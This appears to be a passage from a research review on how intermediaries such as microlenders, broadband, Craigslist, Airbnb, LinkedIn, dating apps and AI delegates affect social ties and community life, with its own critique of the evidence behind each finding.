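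5. Everyone else now has less reason to go, because there are fewer people to see. They also go less often, and so they miss each other.

A small drop in how often people visit the tea shop can cause a proportionally larger drop in ties. If two people each visit on 60% of evenings, independently of each other, both are there on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of evenings. If each drops to 50%, both are there on 25%. Each has cut their visits by a sixth, but their chance of meeting has fallen by almost a third. In the model, the number of lasting ties falls in the same proportion as the chance of meeting.

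An example with invented numbers shows how other people's loans could cause this drop between two people who never borrow. Suppose that non-borrowers decide how often to go by this rule:

share of evenings = 0.12 + 0.5 × borrowers' share + 0.3 × other non-borrowers' share

At first everyone goes on 60% of evenings, which fits the rule (0.12 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.60). Then borrowers cut back to 46%, so non-borrowers cut back to 53% (0.12 + 0.23 + 0.18). Non-borrowers now find fewer of each other there too, so they cut back further and settle at 50% (0.12 + 0.23 + 0.15). Two non-borrowers now meet on 25% of evenings instead of 36%, although they like each other as much as before and neither has taken a loan. When borrowers cut back, they considered only their own evenings and not this loss to others.

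In this example, non-borrowers cut back on socializing less than borrowers. But they can cut back more than borrowers if they value ties with borrowers more than borrowers value ties with them. Borrowers who no longer need informal loans may then turn down a non-borrower's friendship even when the two meet, which gives non-borrowers another reason to stay home.

The researchers considered several other explanations:

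- **Prosperity.** Loans might have made whole communities richer, so that people needed each other less. But the incomes of unlikely borrowers in Hyderabad did not detectably change.
- **Time spent with other borrowers.** Borrowers might have replaced old friends with people from their loan meetings. In that case, ties between borrowers and non-borrowers should have suffered most, and they did not.
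- **Shared friends.** Two non-borrowers might have depended on a mutual friend who borrowed. But in Karnataka, trios made up entirely of unlikely borrowers were also less likely to stay intact (by 7.8 points, p = 0.008).

The tea-shop model fits the results better than these alternatives. However, the surveys recorded who dealt with whom, not how often people went out, so the model's central step is an inference. Banerjee and colleagues accept that another mechanism could be responsible.

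### Services that brought people closer

Microfinance can also create ties. For *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013) worked with a lender in Kolkata whose clients repaid loans at group meetings in one member's house. They randomly assigned groups of about ten first-time borrowers, all women, to meet weekly or monthly. Meetings lasted 18 minutes on average, and the women chatted on the way there and while they waited to pay.

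More than a year after the loans ended, women from the weekly groups saw each other outside meetings 37% more often than women from the monthly groups. They were also more likely to have celebrated the festival of Durga Puja together (22% of pairs, compared with 15%), although most pairs were no longer in the same loan group. Their ties had grown as a by-product of attending loan meetings, much as Coleman would have predicted.

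These ties had practical benefits. The researchers entered each woman in a lottery for shop vouchers and let her give extra tickets to members of her old group, though doing so lowered her own chance of winning. When the prize was easy to share, women whose groups had met weekly gave 32% more tickets than women whose groups had met monthly. The women from weekly groups were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to default on their next loan. In a smaller lottery with 106 women, those who had met weekly gave no fewer tickets to people outside their group, so the new ties did not seem to replace old ones. Many women in the area spent much of their free time alone and wanted more friends.

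Feigenberg, Field and colleagues (*Do Group Dynamics Influence Social Capital Gains Among Microfinance Clients?*, 2014) found that weekly meetings also increased contact between women who had already been borrowing together for more than a year. The increase was larger for women who needed their husband's permission to visit a neighbour (0.93 standard deviations against 0.54).

The Kolkata results don't contradict those from Karnataka and Hyderabad. Borrowers can grow closer to each other while ties in the rest of the community become fewer. The Kolkata experiments compared borrowers who met often with those who met rarely, and did not include places without a lender.

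Results from other programmes vary:

- **Savings accounts in Nepal.** Comola and Prina (2023), in *The Interplay among Savings Accounts and Network-Based Financial Arrangements*, studied an experiment that offered accounts to randomly chosen households in 19 villages. A year later, those households were lending and giving more to others, including households that had received no offer.
- **Savings accounts in Kenya.** Comola and Prina cite one study in which account holders sent more to people in their village, and another, of vulnerable women, in which transfers fell by 53% when both partners received the offer of an account.
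- **Village development grants in The Gambia.** Heß, Jaimovich and Schündeln (2021), in *Development Projects and Economic Networks*, found that a randomly allocated programme reduced transfers between villagers. They suggest that the economy became more formal, and that favouritism in sharing out the benefits damaged social capital.

The Nepal experiment could not have detected the kind of loss the tea-shop model predicts, because it compared households within the same village. If everyone there had gone out less, both groups would have lost ties and the comparison would have shown no difference. Still, the savings accounts left people with more to give, whereas weekly loan repayments can leave borrowers with less. A service's effect on ties may depend on whether it makes users better able to help others as well as less in need of help.

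### What carries over to AI delegates

AI delegates could set off the same chain of events if they reduce the practical needs that bring people together. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the step in which users see less of other people. The researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Those who went without it for two weeks reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and less loneliness (0.10). In 7.7% of their comments, they mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

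These effects are small, and participants reported their own contact, knowing they had given up AI. Zhao and colleagues also studied only users, so their experiment cannot show whether non-users lose ties. Participants gave up assistants in general, which they used mostly for information and advice, not agents that book and negotiate. The pattern may be similar at work. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 office and other knowledge workers were less inclined to ask colleagues for help in imagined situations where they used AI.

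The Indian results suggest that a minority of AI users could be enough to affect everyone, since fewer than one household in five took a loan in Karnataka. But households there had nine ties on average, and likely borrowers had about two more than other households, so many people would have noticed their absence. If the first people to use AI delegates already rarely talk to their neighbours, the same share of users would do less damage.

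There are several reasons to expect smaller effects from AI delegates. In poor communities, ties serve as insurance, and a family may need a neighbour's loan to get through a bad month. The couple with the leaking pipe have a bank account and a landlord who is responsible for repairs, so they lose less if they drift away from the neighbour downstairs. For the same reason, fewer of their ties may depend on practical need. Using an AI agent also doesn't commit people to weekly repayments that leave them less able to help others.

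The number of ties seems to have fallen in both Karnataka's villages and Hyderabad's neighbourhoods. Households in Karnataka had ties with about 11% of the others in their village, compared with about 3% in Hyderabad's neighbourhoods, so the loss may not depend much on the close contact of village life. In Hyderabad, the loss was still visible two years after lending stopped. If AI delegates had a similar effect, ties might not return quickly when people stopped using the delegates.

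AI delegates could do more harm than the lenders did in one respect. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026) reports that BSS lent mainly to women in small groups who shared responsibility for repayment. This gave its customers a reason to deal with each other, whereas an agent that finds a plumber doesn't introduce the couple to anyone else who needs one.

On the other hand, agents could make people less dependent on chance meetings. The two tea drinkers would still see each other if they agreed to go on the same evenings, and Banerjee and colleagues note that if people could freely choose whom to meet, ties between non-borrowers should have persisted or even increased. An agent can make such agreements easier by finding an evening when two old friends are both free. It helps less when a neighbour has no agent, or when two people who would have become friends at the tea shop have never met.

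## Online platforms, neighbourhoods and civic participation

The lenders in India changed what people needed from their neighbours. Online services can also change how people spend their evenings, how local newspapers are funded and who lives next door. Natural experiments on broadband, Craigslist and Airbnb tracked these changes across whole neighbourhoods, including residents who never used the service. All three services are much older than AI agents, so the experiments are more useful for identifying mechanisms than for predicting the size of any effect.

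### Broadband and British associations

*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) studies how broadband affected civic participation in Britain. Broadband began to travel over copper telephone wires around 2000, and the first two kilometres of wire between the local exchange and a house cut its speed by about half. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s for telephone calls, whose quality did not depend on that distance. The study uses yearly surveys of the same people to compare how participation changed after broadband took off in 2005 among those living closer to an exchange and those living further away.

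The table shows the effect of living 1.8 km closer, which is one standard deviation in distance. The falls are relative to the share of people who took part, so the 19% fall for political parties is only about half a percentage point.

| Type of organisation | Share taking part | Fall from living 1.8 km closer |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the six types studied | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| Volunteering-type groups (voluntary service, environment, scouts) | 9.3% | 7.8% |
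| Voluntary service groups alone | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Political parties | 2.8% | 19% |
| Trade unions | 15.4% | 3.6% (weak evidence) |
| Professional associations | 7.8% | No detectable change |

Geraci and colleagues estimate that living near an exchange reduced the participation of about 450,000 residents. They attribute this to faster connections giving people more to do at home with their limited free time. The result for professional associations fits this explanation, since people mostly deal with those through work.

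People closer to an exchange were no less likely to meet friends or talk to neighbours every week, and no less likely to trust others. For friends and neighbours, the margins of error rule out falls of more than about 2%. Geraci and colleagues conclude that broadband displaced bridging social capital but not bonding social capital. But many neighbours are weak ties, and people kept talking to them too. The researchers suggest that people chat with neighbours by chance as they come and go, which takes no planning and little time. A service that gives people fewer reasons to leave the house could still reduce such chats. The survey asked about friends, neighbours and trust only until 2008, before most Britons used social media.

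The main weakness is that distance from the exchange had little effect on who got broadband. Living 1.8 km closer raised the chance of having it at home by only about 0.9 percentage points, less than the 1.3-point fall in participation. Most of the effect must therefore come from faster connections among people who would have had broadband anyway, unless distance also reflects something else about where people live. Geraci and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in each neighbourhood and found no sign that people near exchanges were already withdrawing before 2005. They also warn that many respondents didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband, so the 0.9 points may be too low. For volunteering-type groups, the evidence comes mostly from 2005 to 2008, and the estimate for later years is small and uncertain.

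### Why East Germany was different

A similar accident in East Germany had a different result. After reunification, the state telephone company installed the most advanced fibre-optic telephone lines of the day in 213 areas, which held about 11% of East German households. These lines turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the standard broadband technology, so the areas had to wait years for fast internet. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2014), in *Surfing Alone?*, followed just over 3,000 people inside and outside these areas. By 2008, those inside were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband at home.

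People without broadband fell behind everyone else by 0.11 standard deviations on an index that combined going out, seeing friends and relatives, volunteering and political interest, the opposite of what we would expect if broadband damaged social life. From this gap, Bauernschuster and colleagues calculated that getting broadband raised the index by about 1.3 standard deviations. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the estimate is so imprecise that it is also compatible with slight harm. The study is therefore stronger evidence that broadband did no serious damage than that it helped. Deutsche Telekom, which had inherited the faulty network, supplied data and part of the funding.

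Geraci and colleagues think the two countries may differ because people used the internet differently, with commercial use displacing civic activity and communal use supporting it. In 2005, Britons were more likely than Germans to go online for shopping, games and other private entertainment, while Germans were more likely to use the internet to keep in touch with people, follow public affairs and deal with public institutions. Germans were also more active in civic life beforehand, so a faster connection may have helped them do more of what they already did.

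This account is plausible, but it comes from comparing two countries that differ in many other ways, and the researchers present it as descriptive evidence. It also fits poorly with research cited by Bauernschuster and colleagues, which found that the internet reduced voter turnout in West Germany. Their estimates for East Germany rule out even a small fall in turnout. If German habits protected civic life, they should presumably have done so in the west too.

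Changes within one country are better evidence that how people use the internet matters. Geraci and colleagues cite a study of Italy in which broadband at first reduced political engagement, but social media later revived interest in public affairs. They also cite an experiment in which using Facebook crowded out face-to-face meetings. So social media can bring people into politics while reducing the time they spend with friends.

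### How free classified ads weakened local newspapers

Before the mid-1990s, an American selling a used bicycle often paid for a classified ad in the local paper. Around 2000, classified ads brought in about 30% of newspapers' revenue, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025). Craigslist, a website that started in San Francisco in 1995, let people post most of these ads for free. It added local sites gradually, covering 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

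Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used the gradual spread of Craigslist to separate its effect on newspapers from that of the rest of the internet. They compared newspapers before and after a local site opened with newspapers elsewhere, and newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that did not. Craigslist opened first in larger places with better internet access. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no sign that it had picked places where newspapers were already strong or weak.

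Their results form a chain:

1. **Staff.** In a 2021 draft, Djourelova and colleagues estimated that papers cut about 6% of the newsroom and management jobs they tracked after Craigslist arrived, and 14% if they relied on classified ads. Papers did not close more often. Editors covering politics lost their jobs disproportionately, while sports and entertainment were largely unaffected.
2. **Coverage.** Papers mentioned candidates in local congressional races 12% less on average, Butts reports. The 2021 draft had put the fall in coverage of local representatives at around 30% in affected papers, so the size of this effect depends on the comparison.
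3. **Readers.** Fewer people read the paper, especially those interested in news, and they did not make up for it with news from elsewhere.
4. **Votes.** Turnout did not detectably change, but fewer people split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates did better.

In *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, Hayes and Lawless (2018) followed the same people from 2010 to 2014 and found that they became less engaged in civic life where local papers cut their political coverage.

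Fees for newspaper classifieds had been paying for local political reporters, so people who sold things on Craigslist instead contributed to the loss of those reporters without choosing to. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers, told Butts that many readers had also come across politics only because it was bundled with things they cared about more. This resembles Coleman's account of social capital as a by-product, though here the by-product is shared knowledge of local affairs. An intermediary can therefore weaken a community by taking income away from an institution that served it, even if all the intermediary's users are better off.

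Craigslist accounts for only part of the decline of newspapers. Poynter (2010) reports that their revenue from print classifieds fell from $19.6 billion in 2000 to roughly $6 billion in 2009. A study described in NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist* (2016) estimated that they lost $5 billion to Craigslist over the seven years to 2007. Craig Newmark, who founded the site, accepts that it had an effect but argues that papers' troubles date back at least to the 1960s, when television took their readers (Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?*). Television may explain much of the national decline, but it doesn't explain why papers cut more jobs where Craigslist had opened than where it had not.

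A greater limitation for the question of ties is that the researchers measured news and votes, but not whether people knew fewer of their neighbours. Craigslist may even have increased contact between strangers, since free advertisements make it worthwhile to sell something cheap to someone nearby who comes to collect it.

### Airbnb listings and violence in Boston

Airbnb lets people rent out a room or a home to visitors for a few nights. In *Airbnb and neighborhood crime*, Ke, O'Brien and Heydari (2021) used Boston data from 2011 to 2018 to test two reasons why this might increase crime. Visitors might commit or attract crime, in which case crime should rise with the number of visitors in the same year. Or listings might replace long-term residents who know each other and keep order informally. Crime should then rise with the number of listings, after a delay.

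The researchers divided the city into 168 areas of about 4,000 people. They measured listings by the share of buildings that had one, visitors by the number of reviews they left, and crime by emergency calls that the police answered. The average area had 28.6 violent incidents per 1,000 residents each year, including fights, assaults and armed robberies.

| Increase | Extra violent incidents per 1,000 residents: same year | One year later | Two years later |
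|---|---|---|---|
| One more building in every hundred with a listing | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One more review for every hundred homes | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.04 (could be chance) |

An extra 0.55 incidents is an increase of about 2%, or two more a year in an area of 4,000 people. The effect could be considerable where Airbnb was most common, since up to 40% of buildings in some areas had a listing by 2018. Public drunkenness and similar disorder, which people often blame on tourists, did not increase.

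Ke and colleagues interpret the results as a loss of social organisation, meaning residents' ability to uphold shared norms because they know and trust each other. O'Brien told GBH, a Boston broadcaster, that listings are "poking holes in the social fabric". Starkville Daily News' *An increase in Airbnb rentals is linked to more crime* quotes him as saying that the relationships he has in mind can be "as little as being familiar strangers". Familiar strangers recognise each other on the street but may never have spoken, so they don't have even a weak tie. If he is right, a neighbourhood can lose something valuable that a survey of friends and acquaintances would miss.

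However, the researchers did not measure whether residents knew or trusted each other, so this explanation is an inference from the timing and from the difference between listings and reviews. The timing is unclear because violence was also higher in the year before listings increased, which the later increase cannot explain. Ke and colleagues respond that yearly data do not show exactly when listings arrived, and that they found no such link two years before. The difference between listings and reviews is also unclear. The estimates for reviews were positive too, and the estimate for one year later was close to statistical significance, so visitors may have caused some of the increase in violence.

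Airbnb rejected the study. Its objections vary in strength:

- **One city.** Airbnb called Boston an unrepresentative sample for conclusions about the whole country (Euronews (2021)). The researchers themselves list the single city as a limitation. eGlobal Travel Media mentions a study of Barcelona with similar conclusions.
- **Missing causes.** According to Starkville Daily News, Airbnb said the researchers had not controlled for new construction or overall economic conditions. They had adjusted for income, and in a further check for racial composition and home ownership, but not for construction.
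- **Wrong dates.** The researchers dated early listings by when the host joined. Airbnb replied that people can join as guests years before they let anything (*Why Do Some Crimes Increase When Airbnbs Come to Town*, 2021). This is a serious problem for 2011 to 2014, but yearly records of actual listings were available from 2015, when most of the growth took place.

A 2018 law could allow a better test of whether short-term rentals cause violence. The law drastically limited the potential number of these rentals in Boston, according to Universal Hub's *Northeastern study says violent crime increases when Airbnb units open up*. If rentals do cause violence, it should have fallen most, after a year or two, in the areas that lost the most listings.

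Little of this carries over directly to AI delegates, since an agent that books a plumber doesn't turn a neighbour's flat into visitor accommodation. The closest parallel is that people can lose the benefit of living among neighbours they recognise because of other people's transactions, as happened to Indian households that never borrowed.

### Platforms that bring people together

Some platforms exist to create ties, and the best evidence that they can do so comes from LinkedIn, a social network for work. In 2022, researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT published an analysis of experiments on the feature that suggests people a member may know. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn had randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of this feature, and some versions led members to add more weak ties than others did.

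The researchers then examined whether the new ties led to jobs. They counted a success when a member joined a company where the other person had already worked for at least a year, provided the two had been connected for at least a year. Ties between people who exchanged few messages helped most. A new tie was also more useful if the two people shared some contacts, but it became less useful beyond about ten. The results supported Granovetter's argument, except that people with hardly any shared contacts helped less than people with a few.

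Without the random variation, the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion, because members' strong ties were more closely associated with new jobs. The same problem could affect any study that simply compares people who use AI agents with people who don't.

The experiments show that software can supply bridging ties on a large scale, and that its designers influence which kinds of ties people form. But a LinkedIn connection can be no more than a click, and help finding a job is only one benefit of ties. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in industries that use less of it, so suggested weak ties may help a plumber less than a programmer. Two of the researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees.

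Online tools can also strengthen ties between neighbours. Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman's *Neighboring in Netville* (2003) studied a new suburb near Toronto in the late 1990s, where many homes had a high-speed local network and an email list for residents. Connected residents knew the names of about three times as many neighbours as unconnected residents did. They also used the list to organise against the developer over faults in their houses, as the residents of Coleman's wartime housing project had done. The connections were not assigned at random, and people who had just moved to a new suburb had unusually good reasons to get to know each other.

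Larger networks can also help people act together. Geraci and colleagues cite research on VK, Russia's most used social network, which found that the network's spread made protests against electoral fraud easier to organise in 2011. It also found that VK increased support for the government overall, so more protest did not mean that most people agreed with the protesters.

### When a platform displaces ties and when it supplies them

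LinkedIn's suggestions succeed when two people connect, and the suburb's email list was useful only if neighbours wrote to each other. An AI delegate, however, succeeds when it completes an errand, and its owner will usually be just as satisfied if it does so without bringing people into contact. In Perplexity's records, people asked agents to shop far more often than to send email or manage a calendar. If the British and German results do reflect the difference between commercial and communal use, this mix of tasks is closer to the British case.

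A platform that connects its users can still weaken a community. Craigslist brought buyers and sellers together, but it also weakened the newspapers that their advertising fees had supported. Its effect depended on what those fees had paid for. Local shops could lose business in a similar way if AI agents start buying from elsewhere.

Suppose a hardware shop has 100 customers a day and earns £4 from each, giving it £400 to cover £370 of rent and wages. If ten customers let AI agents order from a warehouse instead, the shop earns £360 and eventually closes. The other 90, none of whom uses an agent, then lose the shop, the owner's advice on old valves and the chance to meet each other at the counter. If the agents also send the shop five new customers a day who would not otherwise have found it, it earns £380 and stays open. The effect on the neighbourhood depends on whether agents choose local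 sellers, how close those sellers already are to closing, and whether another meeting place would replace the shop.

Geraci et al. and Bauernschuster et al. both mention the worry that online shopping and banking reduce face-to-face contact, but neither measured contact with shopkeepers or bank clerks. Evidence on such contact would be more relevant to AI delegates than evidence on broadband as a whole, because delivery and ride-hailing apps replace particular errands and conversations. A useful study would follow both the regular customers who switched and those who did not.

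Designers could also make a delegate behave more like the email list. If six flats in the couple's building have leaking pipes, each household's agent could ask permission to tell the others. The tenants would then have a reason to talk to each other.

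## Online dating and the decline of introductions by friends

For most of the last century, many Americans met their partners through friends and relatives. Dating sites and apps have taken over much of this matchmaking within a generation. Their history is one of the longest records of software replacing a human go-between in people's closest relationships.

### What a friend adds to an introduction

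Suppose the couple with the leaking pipe met at a barbecue because the two friends they now have to dinner thought they would get on. The friends knew that he was kind but always late, which he would probably not have mentioned in a dating profile. If he had treated her badly, he would have had to face people he saw every month, and the friends would have been embarrassed at having recommended him. When the relationship worked out, the couple already had friends in common.

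Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, describe an introduction by a friend as a guarantee that someone trustworthy has vetted and vouched for a potential partner. A stranger's profile carries no such guarantee. In Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), a 27-year-old woman in Chicago recalls a date from Hinge who was shorter than he had claimed and did not have the job listed on his profile. A mutual friend would probably have known about the job. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that people misrepresent themselves more in online dating than they did in dating before the internet.

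Friends and family also have limits as matchmakers. Most know only a few single people, and may not know what those people want in a partner. Some people would rather not discuss their love life with their mother. Someone who feels threatened by a stranger on an app can block him, but may run into a friend's friend again at the next party. Families tended to promote the matches their community found most acceptable, which did little to help people who wanted a different kind of partner. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, compared with 39% of heterosexual couples.

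### How Americans have met their partners

Rosenfeld and colleagues used two national surveys, from 2009 and 2017, in which people wrote about how they met their partner. The 2017 survey included 2,997 stories about heterosexual couples. The table shows how these couples met, by the year they met. The mid-century figures are approximate and come from a summary of the same research in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025). A couple can count in more than one row.

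| How the couple met | Mid-20th century | 1995 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | – | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 13% | 19% | 27% |
| Through or as coworkers | 8% | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| At primary or secondary school | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Through or as neighbours | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| In church | 9% | 7% | 4% |

Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. The apparent rise in couples meeting at bars and restaurants came entirely from couples who had found each other online and went there for their first date.

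More than half of the decline in introductions by relatives came before 1995, when hardly anyone met online. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute it to people marrying later and young adults becoming more independent of their parents. Meetings through neighbours, church and school had also been falling since about 1940. The internet is a better explanation for the decline in introductions by friends, which were still by far the most common way to meet in 2009 and then fell sharply.

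Friends introduced a shrinking share of the couples who met online, even though online tools could have helped friends make introductions, much as the telephone helped people keep up with relatives. A friend can forward a profile or introduce two people on Facebook, and the researchers counted such couples as having met both online and through friends. Among couples who met online, a third person had brought together 11.2% in the 2009 survey and only 3.7% in the 2017 survey. In the later survey, 89.5% had been complete strangers.

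The percentages don't show how many introductions friends stopped making, because online dating may have created couples who would not otherwise have met. If friends introduced 33 of every 100 new couples in 1995 and that number never fell, an extra 65 couples would have reduced their share to 20% (33 ÷ 165). Online dating surely created some extra couples, but an increase that large is hard to believe. The Pudding's *A love story* (2026) notes that a record number of Americans are not getting married. Friends therefore probably introduce fewer couples than they used to.

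Newer figures are higher but less reliable. For *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2023) interviewed 2,107 of the 2017 participants again in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. According to the magazine Dazed, these data show that 55% of heterosexual couples who met in 2022 met online. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, from the Christian group Focus on the Family, puts the online share at more than half in 2021 and the share who met through friends at 15%.

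Few couples got together in those years, though. Rosenfeld (2025), in *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession*, found that only 3.2% of relationships in the 2022 survey, or roughly 40 couples, had begun in the previous 12 months, compared with 5.5% in 2017. Averaging over several years would give a larger sample, but one dominated by the pandemic, when people had fewer chances to meet in person.

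Some couples who meet online do so through social media, forums and similar sites rather than dating apps. Daily Citizen quotes Rosenfeld's estimate that 25% to 30% of couples meet on apps, a share that has barely changed since 2017. In a survey of nearly 17,000 couples by the wedding company The Knot, about 27% had met on a dating site or app (Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025*).

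Many relationships still begin as friendships. The Survey Center on American Life's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Dating Statistics* reports that half of young women were friends with their current partner before they became a couple, compared with 20% of older women. This is consistent with the decline in introductions, since two people can become friends online or at work without anyone introducing them.

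### Whether couples who met online fare worse

In the largest early study, Cacioppo and colleagues (2013) surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met their spouse online were slightly less likely to have separated or divorced, and slightly more satisfied with their marriages. The dating company eHarmony funded the research. Kowal and colleagues cite several later studies that found no difference in satisfaction, and one by Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall (2024) in which people who had met their spouse offline were more satisfied.

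Their own study covers the most countries. They surveyed 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries and compared those whose relationships began in 2010 or later. The scores below range from 1 to 5 and account for age, gender, social status and relationship length.

| Measure | Met offline | Met online |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the relationship | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Intimacy | 4.26 | 4.20 |
| Passion | 4.04 | 3.96 |
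| Commitment | 4.31 | 4.23 |

The gaps are probably real, but they are tiny. Kowal and colleagues describe them as small to moderate, with effect sizes (d) of 0.35 to 0.51, but those values cannot be right for satisfaction. People rated their satisfaction with a whole number from 1 to 5. If the average is 4.28, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.45, which is its value when everyone answers 4 or 5. A gap of 0.08 points therefore gives a d of no more than about 0.18. The study's regression results also show gaps of less than a tenth of a point.

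The crude measure of satisfaction is not enough to explain why these results differ from the early ones. Kowal and colleagues measured satisfaction with one question and love with 15, but the gap between people who met their partners online and those who met offline was about the same on both. The question about how couples met is a bigger problem. It asked only whether they had met online or "in a traditional way", so it grouped dating apps with social media and every other way of meeting online.

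Comparing breakup rates can be misleading when couples have been together for different lengths of time. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, followed American couples from 2009 to 2015. Before adjustment, those who had met online had 2.46 times the odds of breaking up in any given month. But they had been together for 4.4 years on average, compared with 19.1 years for the others, and long relationships seldom end. When he adjusted for this and other differences, the ratio fell to 1.10, which could easily be due to chance. Among couples who had met since 1995, the ratio was 0.96, equivalent to 7.0% of online couples breaking up each year instead of 7.3%. The margin of error for that estimate runs from odds about a third lower to 39% higher.

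The two groups may also have differed before they met their partners. Couples who had met through dating websites married sooner than couples who had met offline. Rosenfeld accepts that this could be entirely because people who were ready to marry chose those websites. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the theory that a huge choice of partners makes people reluctant to commit, because dating websites offer more choice than any other way of meeting. In the 50-country study, people of lower social status were somewhat more likely to have met online. The researchers adjusted for status but had no data on self-esteem or on how secure people feel in relationships, either of which could affect both where people look for a partner and how satisfied they are.

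Another possibility is that dating services became worse at producing lasting couples. Early websites asked for detailed profiles, and eHarmony's questionnaire had 258 questions. Tinder, which arrived in 2012, let people accept or reject strangers by swiping on their photos. The couples in Rosenfeld's study had all met by March 2009, while most of the relationships that Kowal and colleagues compared began after Tinder's launch. This timing is consistent with a decline, but Rosenfeld and colleagues also found no link between how couples met and whether they broke up in the 2017 survey, which covers several years when Tinder was in use.

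Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, compared US counties over time to study the effects of dating websites and, later, dating apps. Counties where many people date online differ in other ways, so the researchers predicted each county's use from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. This should work because dating services become more attractive when more people nearby join them. The researchers estimated that between 2002 and 2013, a 1% increase in the use of dating websites raised divorces by 0.50% and had no detectable effect on marriages. Between 2017 and 2023, a 1% increase in the use of apps reduced marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%.

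There may have been fewer divorces only because there were fewer marriages. In the website era, people may have divorced because their marriages were worse, or because the websites made it easier to find someone else. The method also works only if nothing else links marriages in one county to dating in the next, but something like a factory closure could affect both. Without this method, the data showed no clear relationship. The researchers say the method relies on strong assumptions, so these estimates are weak evidence that apps reduce marriage.

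In a January 2026 survey of 2,012 US adults by SSRS (2026), 58% said relationships that begin on dating sites or apps are just as successful as others, and 37% said they are less successful. Half of those who had ever used a dating site or app had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there.

### Shared friends and ties across groups

Couples who met online may have different ties to other people, even if they are just as happy together. The Pudding describes newer couples as living on "a social island" because they are less likely to have known the same people before they met. Kowal and colleagues cite research in which couples who met online received less support from friends and family. If the couple in the flat had met on an app and then quarrelled, nobody would have known both of them well enough to help.

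However, two strangers who become a couple can connect more people than two friends of friends can. Suppose each partner has ten friends. If they met through friends and already have four in common, each has six friends the other doesn't know, which makes 36 possible new ties (6 × 6). If they have no friends in common, there are 100 (10 × 10). These ties form only if the couple bring their friends together, and the national surveys of how couples met have not established whether they do. Data on what couples knew about each other's friends at the start can't show how many friends they share five years later.

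Online dating could also create bridging ties if it brings together people from different groups. In 2017, the economists Josué Ortega and Philipp Hergovich used a mathematical model to predict that online dating would greatly increase marriages between people of different races. Most people's friends are of their own race, so introductions by friends tend to produce couples of the same race. Even a few links to strangers could change that.

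Comparisons of individual couples mostly support the prediction. Kowal and colleagues cite three studies, including one by Reuben Thomas (2020), in which couples who met online were less similar in education, ethnicity and religion. But people open to a partner from another group may be more likely to look online.

Ershov and colleagues' county-level study reached the opposite conclusion on race, estimating that 1% more use of dating apps raised the percentage of same-race couples by 0.064%. Its results on education agree with the other studies, at least for the era of websites, when greater use led to more couples with different levels of education. The figures cover all the couples in a county, however they met, so apps could produce many mixed couples and still have little effect on the total, or an effect hidden by changes in who marries at all. Because the county estimates rely on strong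 assumptions, the comparisons of couples are somewhat better evidence about whom people meet online, though they don't prove that the internet caused the difference.

People can also use a large choice of potential partners to find someone like themselves. In the SSRS survey, 33% of people who had used dating services said shared political beliefs were very important in a match, rising to 53% among Democrats. An app can screen thousands of strangers by political belief, whereas a friend may know only a couple of single people to suggest.

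### AI matchmakers and AI-written profiles

Dating companies have turned to AI while losing users. Bumble, which was worth $13 billion when it went public in 2021, sold for $1.3 billion in 2026, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026). In March, it had presented an AI matchmaker called Bee. The Next Web (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user talks to Bee privately, by text or voice, about their values, way of communicating and what they want from a relationship.
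2. Bee looks for another user who seems compatible.
3. Both people receive a summary of why they might suit each other.
4. They take over from there, and arrange the conversation and the date themselves.

Bee therefore advises users rather than acting for them. In May, Bumble announced that it would also remove the swipe (ABC7's *Dating app Bumble is ending swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* (2026)). It planned to start in some markets from the last quarter of 2026. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) reports that another company, Known, held a party where guests opened an envelope to learn whom its AI had chosen for them.

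An AI matchmaker could restore part of what a friend contributes. It can learn what both people want, which friends and mothers often don't know, and it can search far more candidates. But it learns this from the users themselves, and a man who is always late may not mention it or even realise it, though his friends know. A company that sells subscriptions also has a reason to keep people single, which a friend does not, because it loses two customers when a match succeeds. It still has some reason to make good matches, because a reputation for them attracts new users.

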